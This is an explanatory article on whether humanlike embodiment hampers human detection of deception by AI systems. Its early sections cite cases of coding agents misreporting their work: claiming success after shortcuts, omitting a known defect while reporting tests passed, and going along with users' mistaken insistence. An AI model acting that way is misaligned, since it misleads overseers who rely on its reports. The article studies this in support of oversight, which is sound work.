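# Does a humanlike face, voice or body make it harder for people to detect deception by AI?

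## What counts as detecting deception, and how it is measured

Deception detection is the task of telling lies from truths. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1940s, almost always with one person judging another. Many AI systems now talk through synthetic voices, animated faces or robots. Humanlike embodiment means presenting an AI through a human-seeming face, voice or body, on a screen or as a robot. An evaluator is a person whose task is to judge whether an AI system's statements or conduct are honest, including its reports on its own work. Whether embodiment makes the evaluator's job harder is still an open question. No published experiment seems to have given evaluators the same true and deceptive AI statements as text, as voice and as an avatar, and then measured how well they distinguish the true statements from the deceptive ones. The evidence therefore has to come from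 neighbouring fields, and it is easy to misread without some definitions and arithmetic.

A coding agent, an AI system that edits software and runs commands by itself, might run a test that fails and then write to its human reviewer, "The test passed." The same agent could instead say this through an avatar, an animated human face with a synthetic voice. The same log would expose the falsehood in both cases, but with the avatar the reviewer could also judge demeanour, meaning how honest the speaker looks and sounds, apart from what it says.

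### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief on purpose, so an honest mistake does not count. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) quotes a common definition in psychology, by Aldert Vrij, which also depends on what the speaker thinks. Under this definition, a deceiver deliberately tries, without forewarning, to make someone believe what the deceiver considers untrue, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

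Deception by software is often hard to distinguish from error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues claims by agents that do not match what the agents did. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstate success. In one case, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page still requested only 100 results because the interface supplied its own limit, bypassing the new default. The report was false, but an agent that had failed to check the interface would have written the same thing.

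A trace in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, is harder to excuse. The agent found a defect in the code and left the file as it was. It then reported that all tests passed, the workspace was verified and the task was ready for release. The visible tests had passed, but the report misled by leaving out the defect. Hidden tests later failed too, but the benchmark does not count that failure as something the agent had to disclose, since only the evaluators could see it. The benchmark compares the agent's report with what the agent's own record shows it had found. This is a sensible working rule for "on purpose" in a machine, and it leaves aside whether software has intentions in the full human sense.

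The distinction matters for embodiment because a speaker who sincerely believes a falsehood has nothing to hide, so the speaker's face and tone of voice cannot reveal it. People can detect the falsehood only by checking the facts.

Deceptions also differ in what they are about, and the philosopher John Danaher proposed three types of robot deception on this basis. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues wrote a short story about each type and gave each of 498 online participants one of the stories.

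- **External state deception** misrepresents the world outside the robot. A care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon. He died about three years ago.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has. A cleaning robot in a holiday rental films the guest, who has no idea that it can record.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. A shop robot that cannot feel anything helps to carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow.

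Participants rated the faked soreness about as deceptive as the lie to Maria (60.4 and 62.4 on a scale from 0 to 100), so ordinary readers recognise the superficial type as deception.

The false test report is deception about the world. An avatar can add deception about the machine, for example by delivering the report with a look of relief that corresponds to nothing inside the system. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and writers on robot ethics call the hidden and superficial types of deception "dishonest anthropomorphism". Rosero and colleagues point out that any design that suggests a humanlike social capacity or role is enough, even without a body. A text-only agent that writes "I was worried about this one" arguably qualifies. An evaluator may recognize that the relief is feigned and still believe that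 the test passed. Experiments on whether people take a robot's feelings at face value therefore provide little evidence, on their own, about whether they would catch a false report.

### Trust, belief and discrimination

Detecting deception requires believing true statements more often than false ones, an ability called discrimination. A reviewer who accepts or rejects every statement has no discrimination. Studies of humanlike machines also measure two things that can be mistaken for it. One is the reviewer's attitude towards the speaker, such as liking an avatar or rating it as trustworthy. The other is whether the reviewer believes a particular statement, such as an AI's claim that a test passed.

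People can believe more statements without becoming worse at telling truths from lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication effort in which people with more general trust in others called more statements true but were no better or worse at detecting deception. *I Told You So!* (2026) also treats the credibility of statements and the discrimination of truths from lies as separate outcomes, and reports that the form of presentation had no significant effect on either. So an experiment showing that people trust a speaking avatar more than a chat window doesn't by itself show that they are worse at telling the avatar's lies from its truths.

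### Measuring discrimination and bias

The standard figures for human lie detection come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each about 52 seconds long and from a different speaker. Bond and DePaulo excluded judges who knew the speaker, had been trained by the experimenters, or had aids such as a polygraph, so the 54% applies to unaided judgments about strangers. Accuracy varied little across 292 groups of judges. The best group averaged 73%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%.

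A percentage of correct answers mixes up two things, the judge's ability and the judge's leaning towards one answer. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates them. Suppose that every statement strikes the judge as more or less dishonest. Lies as a group strike the judge as slightly more dishonest than truths, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The judge picks a threshold and says "lie" to everything beyond it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The formulas need only two proportions:

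d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The hit rate, H, is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) uses the same labels. The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is zero and smaller proportions give negative numbers.

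Bond and DePaulo's averages give H = 0.47 and F = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. Then z(0.47) is −0.075 and z(0.39) is −0.279, and so

d′ = −0.075 + 0.279 ≈ 0.20

c = −½ × (−0.075 − 0.279) ≈ 0.18

A d′ of zero means chance performance. A d′ of 0.20 means that if someone picks one lie and one truth at random, the lie will seem the more dishonest of the two about 56 times in 100. The positive c indicates a leaning towards "truth", and *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* uses the same convention. Wright and colleagues describe the sign the other way round in their text, but their own results fit the usual convention. Bond and DePaulo themselves report a mean d′ of 0.24, which is slightly higher because they calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and then averaged the results. Their paper also gives an accuracy figure of about 0.40, labelled d, which is not comparable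 with d′ because it is scaled by how much judges vary.

Response bias is a judge's tendency to favour one answer whatever the statement, and truth bias is the common tendency to believe what one hears. Bias varies between studies much more than skill does. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to wrongly accuse more truth-tellers (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53), as one would expect if groups differed mainly in their threshold for calling a statement a lie. Wright and colleagues had 51 people, in small groups, argue for true or false opinions, with £50 prizes for the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge. These judges leaned towards suspicion, calling only 46.7% of statements true. They caught 57.1% of lies but recognised only 51.1% of truths. Their mean d′ was 0.242, almost the same as the meta-analytic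 average, so the competition seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truths.

Embodiment could affect either quantity. A face might lower d′ by drawing the reviewer's attention away from what the report claims and towards how the speaker looks. A pleasant avatar might raise c by making the reviewer want stronger grounds before saying "lie". The table shows what each change would look like, starting from Bond and DePaulo's average judge. The altered values are invented for illustration.

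| Judge | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ | c | Correct overall, if half are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 54% |
| More credulous | 35% | 27% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 54% |
| Less discerning | 43% | 43% | 0 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Both | 31% | 31% | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

In every altered row, people miss more of the avatar's lies. If an experiment showed them only false statements, researchers would see "worse detection" each time and could not tell which change had caused it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A credulous reviewer might need only a warning, but a reviewer who has stopped discriminating would respond to a warning by accusing honest reports as readily as dishonest ones. The effect does not have to be harmful. An avatar that people found creepy would lower c, and one whose expressions differed between lies and truths would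 raise d′.

### When lies are rare

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 judged half lies and half truths. Outside the laboratory, the base rate, or the share of statements that are lies, is usually much lower. For coding agents, the base rate depends heavily on the situation. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of fourteen agent configurations on small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. But when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did.

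Suppose that 5% of an agent's reports are lies and that the reviewer performs like Bond and DePaulo's average judge. Out of 1,000 reports, the reviewer flags about 24 of the 50 lies and about 370 (39%) of the 950 honest reports. Only 6% of those 394 accusations are right. A verdict of "lie" raises the chance that a report is a lie from 5% to 6%, and a verdict of "truth" lowers it to about 4.4%, so the verdict provides almost no information. Even a reviewer who caught all 50 lies would be right in only 12% of accusations if the rate of false alarms stayed the same.

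Percent correct can mislead when lies are rare. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine gives a rule he worked out with Hee Sun Park: overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. If 5% of reports are lies, the average judge's score rises from 54% to 60% with no gain in skill, and someone who believed every report would score 95%. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* uses d′ for this reason, since only a quarter of the trials in two of its experiments contained lies, and calling every trial honest would have scored 75%. The more credulous judge in the table would score 71% on the agent's reports, eleven points above the average judge, while missing more lies. An avatar that made reviewers more credulous could therefore appear to have improved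 their accuracy if the results were read carelessly.

### The truth default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains truth bias by proposing that people presume others are honest. Unless something triggers suspicion, it doesn't even occur to them that a statement might be false. He thinks this default is good on the whole, because communication would hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time, though it means that lies occasionally succeed.

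The theory casts doubt on what the 54% figure measures, because an experimenter who asks "Is this person lying?" has already supplied a trigger. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without such a prompt, people's accuracy at detecting lies in real time approaches zero. For example, participants in psychology experiments almost never suspect a confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant. In the experiments Levine reviews, making people more suspicious raised their accuracy on lies but lowered it on truths, and the gains and losses averaged out. Suspicion therefore changes c but leaves d′ roughly the same.

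*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, focusing on the implications of the even split between lies and truths in almost all the experiments. In the original figures, people correctly judged 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, a gap known as the veracity effect. Because of this gap, the 54% average accuracy is partly a product of the even split. For AI oversight, the separate figures for truths and lies are the ones to use, since the average holds only for an even mix, which is rare in real work.

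Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, point to a rival to the view that belief is a passive default. Adaptive-lie-detector theory holds that people make informed judgments from reliable cues when they have them, and otherwise make an educated guess, which is usually "truth" because most communication is honest. Both accounts predict truth bias in an ordinary experiment. They differ over listeners whom nobody has asked to judge, who on Levine's account never consider whether the speaker is honest. Levine's account also has some trouble with the prize game that Wright and colleagues ran, because their data show a leaning towards "lie", which Levine reports he has never seen in his own. However, a contest in which everyone knows that others are lying is about as strong a trigger for suspicion as one could design.

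In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends the theory to people's dealings with AI, starting with students who used references that an AI system had made up. He calls fact-checking the gold standard for establishing whether information is accurate, which fits his earlier finding that people outside the laboratory mostly discover lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession, and seldom by watching the speaker. An evaluator's job is itself a trigger for suspicion, so evaluators should be less vulnerable than the students were. But a reviewer who reads hundreds of routine reports cannot investigate each one, so something has to prompt them to open the log. A reassuring face could make them less likely to do so, before they have formed any judgment about honesty. An experiment that asks participants to judge every statement would miss this effect.

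## Lie detection between people by video, sound and transcript

Psychologists varied how much of a speaker judges could see and hear long before chatbots had avatars. A channel is the form in which a statement reaches the judge: transcript, sound, silent video, or video with sound. In a typical experiment, researchers film people telling truths and lies, then show some judges the film and give others only the soundtrack or a transcript. The words are the same in all three, so any difference in how well judges tell lies from truths must come from what they can see or hear. Having an avatar read an AI's written report aloud is much like giving judges the film instead of the transcript.

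Courts tend to assume that seeing a witness helps people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that American courts instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". Judges in Canada, Britain and the United States have barred witnesses from giving evidence in a niqab, a veil that covers the face, partly because they assumed that people need to see a face to detect a lie. Media richness theory, from communication research, gives this some support, since it predicts that people handle ambiguous messages better through media with more cues. The opposing view is that attention is limited, so someone watching a speaker's eyes and hands has less of it left for the story, which may contain better evidence.

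### The pooled comparisons

Bond and DePaulo found 50 studies that experimentally varied whether people judged from video, sound or a transcript, and extracted 177 comparisons of how well people told lies from truths. People did worst with silent video, scoring 0.44 standard deviations below those who had video with sound (58 comparisons), 0.37 below those who had only sound (34 comparisons) and 0.28 below those who read a transcript (10 comparisons). These gaps are small in everyday terms, because the standard deviations measure the spread among judges, which is narrow. Across the whole collection of studies, average accuracy was 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound and 54.0% for video with sound.

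Silent video isolates what people can learn from a speaker's appearance, although nobody would oversee an AI system that way. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969 that liars give themselves away through involuntary behaviour, or leakage. They expected little leakage from the face, which people control well, and more from the legs and feet. When Bond and DePaulo sorted the silent videos by what the judges could see, discrimination was close to chance for the face alone (d = 0.01), the body alone (−0.15) and the two together (0.12), and was no better for the body than for the face.

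Adding a picture to sound made almost no difference to how well people detected lies. Across 47 comparisons, video with sound had an advantage of 0.056 standard deviations over sound alone (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 0.11). Transcripts did not differ reliably from either. The interval would rule out harm from seeing the speaker if all the studies estimated the same underlying effect, as Bond and DePaulo's method assumes. But if a face helps people detect some lies and hinders them with others, the average could be near zero and the interval would be too narrow. There is also less evidence on transcripts than on sound, which matters because a transcript is usually the alternative to an avatar when people oversee AI.

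Channels had a clearer effect on response bias. People who heard only sound judged 58.8% of messages true, compared with 56.3% for people with video and sound and 52.2% for people with silent video. In the few experiments that compared them directly, people also believed transcripts less than video with sound. People watching silent video believed 54.4% of messages from speakers with no strong motive to be believed, but only 46.8% from speakers with a strong one. Motivation made no difference to how truthful speakers sounded. Viewers seem to have noticed tension and taken it for dishonesty, though an honest speaker who fears being disbelieved may look just as tense as a liar.

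### Experiments in which seeing the speaker hurt

Some experiments have found much more harm from seeing the speaker than the pooled average suggests. Burgoon, Blair and Strom (2008) had people judge interviews about a mock theft, and the judges were best at telling liars from truth-tellers when they could only hear the speaker. Those with video and sound rated the liars as more credible than the truth-tellers. What they saw misled them, whereas distraction alone would have left them guessing. *I Told You So!* cites two later experiments with similar results. In one, about confessions, judges did worst with video and sound. In the other, listeners outperformed viewers, particularly when the speakers had committed real transgressions.

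The gap was even larger in a recent experiment at the University of Portsmouth, reported in *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load on the Quality of the Forensic Interview* (Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues, 2025). Six volunteers went on a mock secret mission to collect and hide a package. In interviews afterwards, three described the mission truthfully and three lied about where they had met their contact, what the contact looked like, what was in the package and where they had left it. Each of 120 participants imagined being a police officer and either watched or listened to one of the interviews. Listeners judged 61.7% of the interviews correctly, while viewers judged only 35% correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Viewers were least accurate with honest speakers, whom they called liars 80% of the time.

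Listeners also proposed more follow-up questions than viewers (6.3 on average against 4.8), including more of the open or probing kind that interviewers aim for. A reviewer who sees an AI system with a humanlike face or body might likewise ask it fewer such questions, even if the reviewer's verdicts on single statements stayed the same.

The data give little support to the explanation in the University of Portsmouth's press release *Listen closely* (2025), which attributes the gap to mental overload from seeing and hearing at once. Viewers and listeners reported similar mental effort and remembered about the same number of details. The researchers also told viewers, but not listeners, to observe the interviewee's behaviour. Following that instruction may have caused some of the harm, and an ordinary viewer might have watched less intently.

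The experiment was also small. According to Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Levine and others used simulations to recommend at least twelve speakers, and 500 judgments per condition is about the minimum. Giorgianni and colleagues had six speakers and 60 judgments per channel. Only three speakers were honest, and if they happened to look dishonest on camera, that could explain most of the gap. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that viewers would be more suspicious, and so would catch more lies and recognise fewer truths. They did not predict a fall in overall accuracy. Viewers caught fewer lies (50% against 70%), although that difference could easily be chance.

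George (2023) suggests another way that seeing a speaker could make lies harder to detect. People who only listened relied on the voice, and people who watched silent video relied on movement and gaze. People who had both sound and video relied mostly on a few visible cues. Gaze aversion in particular drew their attention away from cues that George considers more reliable, such as the pitch of the voice. The viewers at Portsmouth partly fit this pattern. Those who mentioned the amount of detail in the story or disturbances in the speech tended to judge correctly, and no visible cue was linked to accuracy in the same way.

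### Veils and masks

The court rulings on veils led researchers to test the effect of seeing a witness's face more directly. In *Less is more?*, Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth as witnesses while wearing a niqab, a hijab or no veil. In two studies, with 232 and 291 lay judges, people told lies from truths better when the witness wore either kind of veil, the opposite of what the courts had assumed. The second study, which added judges from the United Kingdom and the Netherlands to those from Canada, only partly replicated the first.

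These results don't establish that hiding the face improved accuracy. A hijab covers the hair and leaves the face in view, yet Lob and colleagues point out that accuracy was higher for the hijab than for the niqab, which covers more. If faces distract judges, the niqab should have helped more. An earlier experiment, in which 90 people judged footage of 60 women, found no significant effect of veils on accuracy or bias, although judges relied more on the witness's words when she wore a niqab. A veil can apparently redirect attention to speech without making anyone better at spotting lies, which counts against the idea that attention is the whole problem.

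In *Unveiling the Truth*, people watched a video of a sexual assault victim testifying and rated her more credible when she wore a hijab or niqab than when she wore neither. Because the experiment measured the credibility of one victim, it cannot show whether veils help people tell true testimony from false.

The same question applies to medical masks, which lack the religious associations. *Deception and lie detection in the courtroom* (2021) reviews the wider literature and concludes that masks will not hamper jurors, because the face and body show virtually no signs of deception. It suggests that jurors might even improve if masks made them pay more attention to speech. In an experiment with masked speakers, participants expected masks to make the task harder, but accuracy generally did not fall. The exception was negative statements, which participants judged more accurately when they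 could see the whole face, so a visible face may sometimes contain useful information.

### When the camera changes the speaker

A channel can affect the person speaking as well as the person judging. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and Communication Media*, Brundell (2011) found that people detected lies better over audio links than over video links. He then selected messages from two speakers, removed the picture from some and added it to others, and gave them to new judges. The new judges' accuracy depended on whether the speaker had originally talked over audio or video, not on which version the judges received. The advantage of audio seems to have come partly from the way people lied when nobody could see them. Two speakers are too few to say how general this is.

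In another experiment, 243 participants played a trivia game with a confederate who encouraged them to cheat, and professional interviewers then questioned them in person or by video conference. The interviewers judged honesty more accurately in person. They also rated liars on video calls as more dominant, involved and relaxed than liars in the same room. The interviewers could see faces in both conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether faces help, but it suggests that recordings leave out something a live interviewer can use.

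A developer can have an avatar speak an AI system's text or show the same text on a screen, so the wording need not change with the channel as a nervous person's might. The closest human comparison is therefore an experiment that uses one set of recordings and varies only the format in which judges receive them. Several of the experiments that found no effect used this design.

### Experiments in which the channel made no difference

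The most recent study is *I Told You So!*, by Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, who published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They filmed 14 people, each describing one real negative event from their lives and one they had made up. The recordings averaged about a minute and a half. They randomly assigned 246 judges to video with sound, sound alone or a transcript, and each judge assessed eight statements, four of them lies, each from a different speaker. They expected the judges with video to do worst, but the format had no significant effect.

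Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, studied lies with much higher stakes, using 20 televised appeals by people with a missing relative. Ten speakers were sincere, and ten had murdered the person they were appealing for. Each of 231 students judged all 20 appeals, which averaged 17 seconds, in one of four channels. Evanoff and colleagues also expected video to make judgments worse, and they too found no reliable difference in overall accuracy between the channels.

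The table shows these two experiments alongside the Portsmouth one. The values of d′ and c come from applying the earlier formulas to the average percentages for each channel. As before, a positive c means that people leaned towards answering "truth".

| Experiment | Channel | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giorgianni and colleagues | Sound | 53.3% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 0.61 | −0.22 |
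| | Video with sound | 20.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% | −0.84 | −0.42 |
| Evanoff and colleagues | Transcript | 63.4% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| | Sound | 52.8% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| | Silent video | 52.9% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| | Video with sound | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| *I Told You So!* | Transcript | 58.8% | 39.5% | 49.1% | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| | Sound | 60.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
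| | Video with sound | 58.2% | 36.6% | 47.4% | −0.13 | 0.27 |

In Evanoff and colleagues' experiment, the channel clearly affected bias. Readers called nearly 12 of the 20 appeals honest, while the other groups split their verdicts almost evenly, so readers recognised more of the sincere appeals and caught fewer of the killers than listeners did. Overall accuracy was, if anything, highest for readers, although the results for lies alone would suggest that transcripts make detection harder. This truth bias in readers conflicts with Bond and DePaulo's pooled result, in which people believed transcripts less than video with sound, and it did not appear in *I Told You So!* The effect of a transcript on bias probably depends on the material, and a written plea for a missing child may be hard to doubt.

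Readers also reported more sadness after sincere appeals than after deceptive ones. This could mean that the words contained information that affected readers' feelings but not their verdicts. But Evanoff and colleagues measured seven emotions in four channels, so a few differences are likely to turn up by chance.

### Too little accuracy to lose

The results of *I Told You So!* are weaker evidence than they first appear against the idea that a face makes lies harder to detect, because its judges could not tell lies from truths in any channel. Listeners judged 39.3% of lies and 39.3% of truths to be lies, which is a d′ of exactly zero, and readers did slightly worse. Distraction by a face could not have lowered performance that was already no better than guessing (a floor effect). A face could still have made these judges worse than chance, as in the experiment by Burgoon and colleagues,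 but only by misleading them consistently. The d′ for video with sound was below zero, at −0.13, but well within the range of chance.

Two features of the design may also have kept visible behaviour from distracting the viewers. Before seeing any statement, every judge said how they thought each of 17 verbal cues, such as the amount of detail or the presence of contradictions, related to lying. That may have turned the viewers' attention to the words. The researchers add that their recordings may have been too short for this distraction to develop.

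The size of the experiment sets another limit. With 246 judges making eight judgments each, every channel received about 656 judgments. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two channels is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 656) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

People did 2.6 points better with sound alone than with video and sound. The 95% interval runs from an 8-point loss for viewers to a 3-point gain. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly 8 points, about 2.8 times the standard error. It is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the 27 points at Portsmouth, at least with material of this kind, but it could easily have missed a loss of 3 or 4 points.

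Lob and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because their readers were accurate enough for a harmful effect of video to show. In the first of their three experiments, 109 people judged 12 statements about a mock theft of an exam, either as text or as video. Half of each group were told to rely only on how detailed the statement was, and the other half judged however they liked. Averaged over both methods, readers were right 58.2% of the time and viewers 55.1%. About two thirds of the viewers who judged freely said they had used nonverbal cues. The researchers found no support for their prediction that video would lower accuracy, but they considered the evidence inconclusive. Based on the spread of scores they report, the true difference could be anything from 3 points in favour of video to 9 points in favour of text. Their later experiments, which used speakers chosen because their gaze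 would mislead judges, did find that video lowered accuracy.

People who read transcripts scored slightly higher than people with video and sound in all three of these recent experiments, by 2.9 points in Evanoff and colleagues' experiment, 1.7 in *I Told You So!* and 3.1 in Lob and colleagues'. The average difference, giving more weight to the more precise results, is about 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 5. This estimate is rough, and the real uncertainty is wider than the interval, because it ignores the variation between speakers and leaves out the older experiments, among which Bond and DePaulo found no reliable difference between transcripts and video with sound.

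At most, this research shows that seeing a speaker adds little accuracy to hearing or reading the words. The evidence that it reduces accuracy is mixed. But even a small loss would matter, because people have so little skill at detecting lies. A drop of 2.6 percentage points would take Bond and DePaulo's average judge from 54% to just over 51%, and would cut d′ from 0.20 to about 0.07. To test for such a loss, researchers would need lies that people can detect reasonably well from a transcript, and several thousand judgments in each channel.

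## Why manner misleads judges of honesty

Viewers in some of these experiments did worse than chance, which distraction alone cannot explain. To score well below 50%, people must take something in the speaker's manner that goes with lying as a sign of honesty, or something that goes with honesty as a sign of lying. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a general account of how people judge things they cannot observe directly, shows how this can happen.

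### The lens model

Judges cannot observe directly whether someone is lying, so they infer it from cues such as the amount of detail in the story, the pitch of the voice or the direction of the eyes. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, applied Brunswik's model to lie detection by giving each cue two correlations. A cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its utilization is its correlation with the judge's belief that the speaker is lying. A cue is diagnostic if its validity is not zero.

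With several cues, the judge's accuracy is the product of three quantities:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of the judgments × matching

r(acc) = R(Dec) × R(Per) × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, so zero means chance. R(Dec) is how well the best statistical combination of the cues predicts who is lying. R(Per) is how well the best combination of the same cues predicts whom the judge will call a liar, and it is high when the judge uses the cues consistently. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it is high when the judge weighs the cues correctly. The equation assumes that the errors in the two sets of predictions are uncorrelated. On that assumption, accuracy can fall below chance only if G is negative, because R(Dec) and R(Per) are never below zero.

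As an invented example, suppose that a judge has two unrelated cues, lack of detail and averted gaze. Lack of detail has a validity of 0.40. The judge adds the cues up with fixed weights, so R(Per) is 1. The last column assumes that half the statements are lies, and that the judge has no response bias and forms impressions that follow bell curves.

| How the judge weighs the cues | Validity of averted gaze | R(Dec) | G | Accuracy, r(acc) | Correct judgments |
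|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail only | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Gaze counts twice as much as detail | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 57% |
| Gaze counts twice as much as detail | −0.40 | 0.57 | −0.32 | −0.18 | 43% |

In the second row, gaze contains no information about lying, but it still varies from speaker to speaker. That variation adds noise to the judge's impression and hides much of what the detail could have revealed. In the third row, liars look at the interviewer more than honest speakers do. The two cues together now predict lying better than before. Anyone who knew about the reversal would do very well, but this judge doesn't know about it and does worse than a coin toss.

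### Weak cues and wrong cues

Most real cues are weaker than the ones in the example. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many behaviours had no discernible link to lying, or only a weak one. Liars and truth-tellers differed in gaze aversion by 0.03 standard deviations. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, point out that the median difference across 88 of the cues was 0.10 standard deviations, meaning that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%. Detail was a stronger cue, as lies contained less of it by 0.30 standard deviations across 24 studies.

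People nonetheless have firm beliefs about how liars behave. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. Many researchers therefore thought people were poor at detecting lies because they relied on the wrong cues. Hartwig and Bond doubted that people can accurately report how they judge whether someone is lying, so they collected studies of 153 groups of speakers and calculated which cues correlated with being judged a liar. The table shows some of their results beside the same cues' correlations with actual lying, which they calculated from DePaulo and colleagues' data.

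| Cue | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Averted gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| High vocal pitch | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Gaze had a weaker link to people's verdicts than the surveys would suggest, and an impression of incompetence had the strongest link. Competence seems almost useless as a sign of honesty, though that estimate comes from only 90 speakers. People also tended to believe speakers with baby faces (−0.37).

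Even so, Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. Across 57 cues, those with higher validity also tended to have more influence on the verdicts (the correlation was 0.59). People's main error was exaggeration, since the average cue correlated 0.25 with their judgments and only 0.09 with lying. Putting their estimates into the equation gives

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

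On these figures, judges who combined the cues perfectly would raise their accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.36. If cues predicted lies as well as they predict the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where the average is 0.80, judges would reach 0.47 without combining the cues any better. The weakness of the cues therefore seems to limit accuracy more than judges' reliance on the wrong ones. The modest results of training fit this. In one meta-analysis, people trained to use cues scored 58%, against 54% for untrained people. Training made people more accurate on lies but slightly less accurate on truths.

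The 0.93 for matching is less secure than the other two figures because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by those two figures, which came from different sets of studies. They note that if the unexplained parts of lying and of judgment are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86. The 0.93 is also an average over ordinary speakers. Trusting eye contact does little harm when eye contact is unrelated to lying, but it would make matching negative with speakers who hold eye contact only when they lie.

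In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) argues that cues to deception are more unstable than weak. Within a typical study, some combination of cues separates lies from truths about 68% of the time, but the useful cues change from one study to the next and sometimes reverse direction. He and his colleagues found this when they trained people to use four cues that earlier research supported. The trainees did worse than both untrained people and people trained on four cues that research had found useless. When the researchers coded the recordings, which came from only two speakers, three of the four supported cues pointed the wrong way. The cues that differed reliably between truths and lies did so by 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations, while the two speakers differed from each other by as much as 2.72.

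### People who look honest

The large gap between those two speakers suggests why manner influences verdicts so much yet helps judges so little. Levine argues that people form a single impression of a speaker's demeanour from many cues that occur together, rather than weighing each cue separately. He and his colleagues identified 11 indicators of a sincere manner, and found that almost everyone believes certain speakers, while others arouse suspicion. A speaker makes a similar impression on different audiences, even across cultures. For most speakers, according to Levine, that impression does not correlate with whether they are being honest.

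Suppose that 80% of judges believe Anna and 30% believe Ben, whether or not the speaker is telling the truth. If each tells as many truths as lies, the judges will be right half the time. If an experimenter happens to record Anna telling the truth and Ben lying, the judges will score 75%. If Anna lies and Ben tells the truth, they will score 25%. The judges are equally unskilled in all three cases. Experiments with few speakers, such as the Portsmouth one, are especially prone to this kind of chance effect.

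If demeanour alone determined people's judgments, average accuracy would be 50%. It is four points higher, which Levine attributes to a few transparent liars, who lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. An analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, with several messages from each speaker, counts against this explanation. Some messages were easier to judge than others, but no speakers were consistently easier to judge. The results fit the idea that people are accurate when a speaker's demeanour happens to match the truth of the message, and inaccurate when it does not.

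### Judging only by detail

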